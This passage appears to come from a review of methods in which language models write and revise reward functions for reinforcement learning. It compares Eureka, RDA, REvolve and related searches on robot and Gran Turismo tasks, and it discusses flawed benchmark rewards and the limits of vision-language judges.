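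GPT-4.1 gave the scores for following instructions, and RDA used GPT-5 as its judge during the search. If the two models miss similar faults, RDA would score well for behaviour that a person would reject. The method also doesn't prevent intermediate rewards from competing with the goal. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

The Gran Turismo search had no task metric either. It started from a single instruction, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Michel Ma and colleagues describe four rounds per search. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and the system trained an agent with each of the five. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data. A researcher watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

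The researchers ran ten searches and compared the final agents with GT Sophy, which was trained with a reward function that experts had refined over a long time. Each agent started in last place against 19 computer-controlled cars. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version of the search | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
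|---|---|---|
| full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| one reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| comments from a language model instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Every search with the full system produced a clean driver, but only three produced one that beat GT Sophy, the expert-designed agent. The limits on contact and leaving the track favoured GT Sophy because they were based on its own agents.

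Without the human comments, most of the final agents drove too roughly, even though the system trained and compared just as many agents. Eureka's results were similar. When a person described in words how a humanoid should run, the resulting policy was slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

The vision-language model agreed with human judges about which agent was better 74% of the time, close to the 79% rate at which the judges agreed with one another. When the model had only the videos, without the driving data, its agreement fell to 63%. The judges also had only the videos, so the model needed the driving data to make up for weaker vision.

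Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have the language model write the metrics as well, from a description of the system and the goal. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They also found that the average reward function their system produces fails, so a designer has to run the search several times to get a good one.

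### Six methods with equal training

These studies differ in their tasks, language models and learning algorithms, so their results aren't directly comparable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes most of these differences by using BIRD to compare Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA and two other methods, R* and CARD, on 21 simulated robot tasks. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which trained only four.

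REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another by more than the margin of error. CARD ran on two of the groups and did worse than the other methods, but by less than one would expect given that it had a tenth of the training. Some methods ran with fewer rewards than their inventors recommend. Eureka and REvolve, for example, normally train 16 policies per round. A larger budget might separate the methods more clearly.

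The paper also tests 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward at any point in training, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by the policy's success at the task;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation.

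Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, one might appear to help by chance, so the evidence for any single choice is weaker than it looks. The ideas that did not clearly help include two that Eureka relies on: showing the model the environment's source code and reporting the reward components separately. Reporting the components separately was important in Eureka's own test. These ideas may help the newer language model less, or their benefit may depend on the task.

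The number of rounds of revision often made little difference. With a budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten robot-arm tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or wrote one and revised it 15 times. On the three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback helped most where the first attempts had not already solved the task.

Revising the rewards also didn't bring them closer to the benchmark's. The paper measured the EPIC distance between them for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. This distance had almost no relation to how well the trained policy did. The search therefore found other rewards that also trained good policies, which fits the earlier point that the best reward for a learning algorithm can differ from the task metric.

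Two simple combinations of existing parts did better than all six published methods. Starting from RDA, the researchers tested 24 variations on four tasks and stopped at one they call ERA-U, which makes five changes to RDA. The language model writes down its idea before the code, and the search keeps the version of the policy that scores best under its own reward. The judge gives finer scores and receives numerical data about the robot. The current best reward stays in place until a new one beats it. The second combination, ERA-S, differs only in ranking policies with the benchmark's reward instead of the judge.

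ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over the 21 tasks, and they kept these places when the researchers left out the tasks used in development. Both recipes start each policy from the best one so far, so their final policies may have had several rounds of training, while Eureka's had only one. RDA also starts from the best policy so far but ranked lower, so the extra training can't explain the whole advantage.

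### What human raters saw

To check whether policies with high benchmark scores behaved as intended, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They judged how fully the robot had done the task and, on most tasks, how natural its behaviour looked.

The clearest failures were on the humanoid walking and crawling tasks. Of 67 policies, nine reached more than 75% of the benchmark's standard for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward. The benchmark's reward was therefore at fault, since even a perfect search for a high score could produce such behaviour.

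The raters' judgements of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple tasks with a robot arm, compared with 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for the humanoids. Over all the tasks, the raters judged that the robot had largely completed its task in 75 clips, and only 11 of these looked unnatural. There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. They agreed well about success but less well about naturalness, although they gave the humanoids the lowest possible rating almost every time.

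The problem remains when a vision-language model is the judge. The model was about as accurate as the human raters on clips with low benchmark scores, but on clips with high scores its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the raters. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. Video also doesn't show some things that matter, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm.

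### What is left for the designer

These searches save the designer the work of writing 40 rewards, reading the training curves and thinking of the next change. In the Gran Turismo search, a person commented on one agent per round and wrote no reward code.

Most methods still train a policy for every reward that passes a few basic checks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the need for repeated training, and Lee and colleagues list the full training run per candidate as a limitation of RDA. They suggest that a language model might find faults in a reward before training begins. ARBO reaches a given score with fewer candidates, but each candidate needs as much training as before.

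The designer also has to supply either the score that guides the search or a judge and a task description, and make sure they are correct. While building BIRD, the researchers found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. The vision-language model had scored the clips filmed from those angles anyway, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they watched the clips.

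The same choice matters at the fork, where the bonus of 0.5 keeps the agent on the tile at γ = 0.9. A search that counts prizes would reject this reward after one training run, but a judge that checks only whether the agent reaches the tile would give it the highest score.
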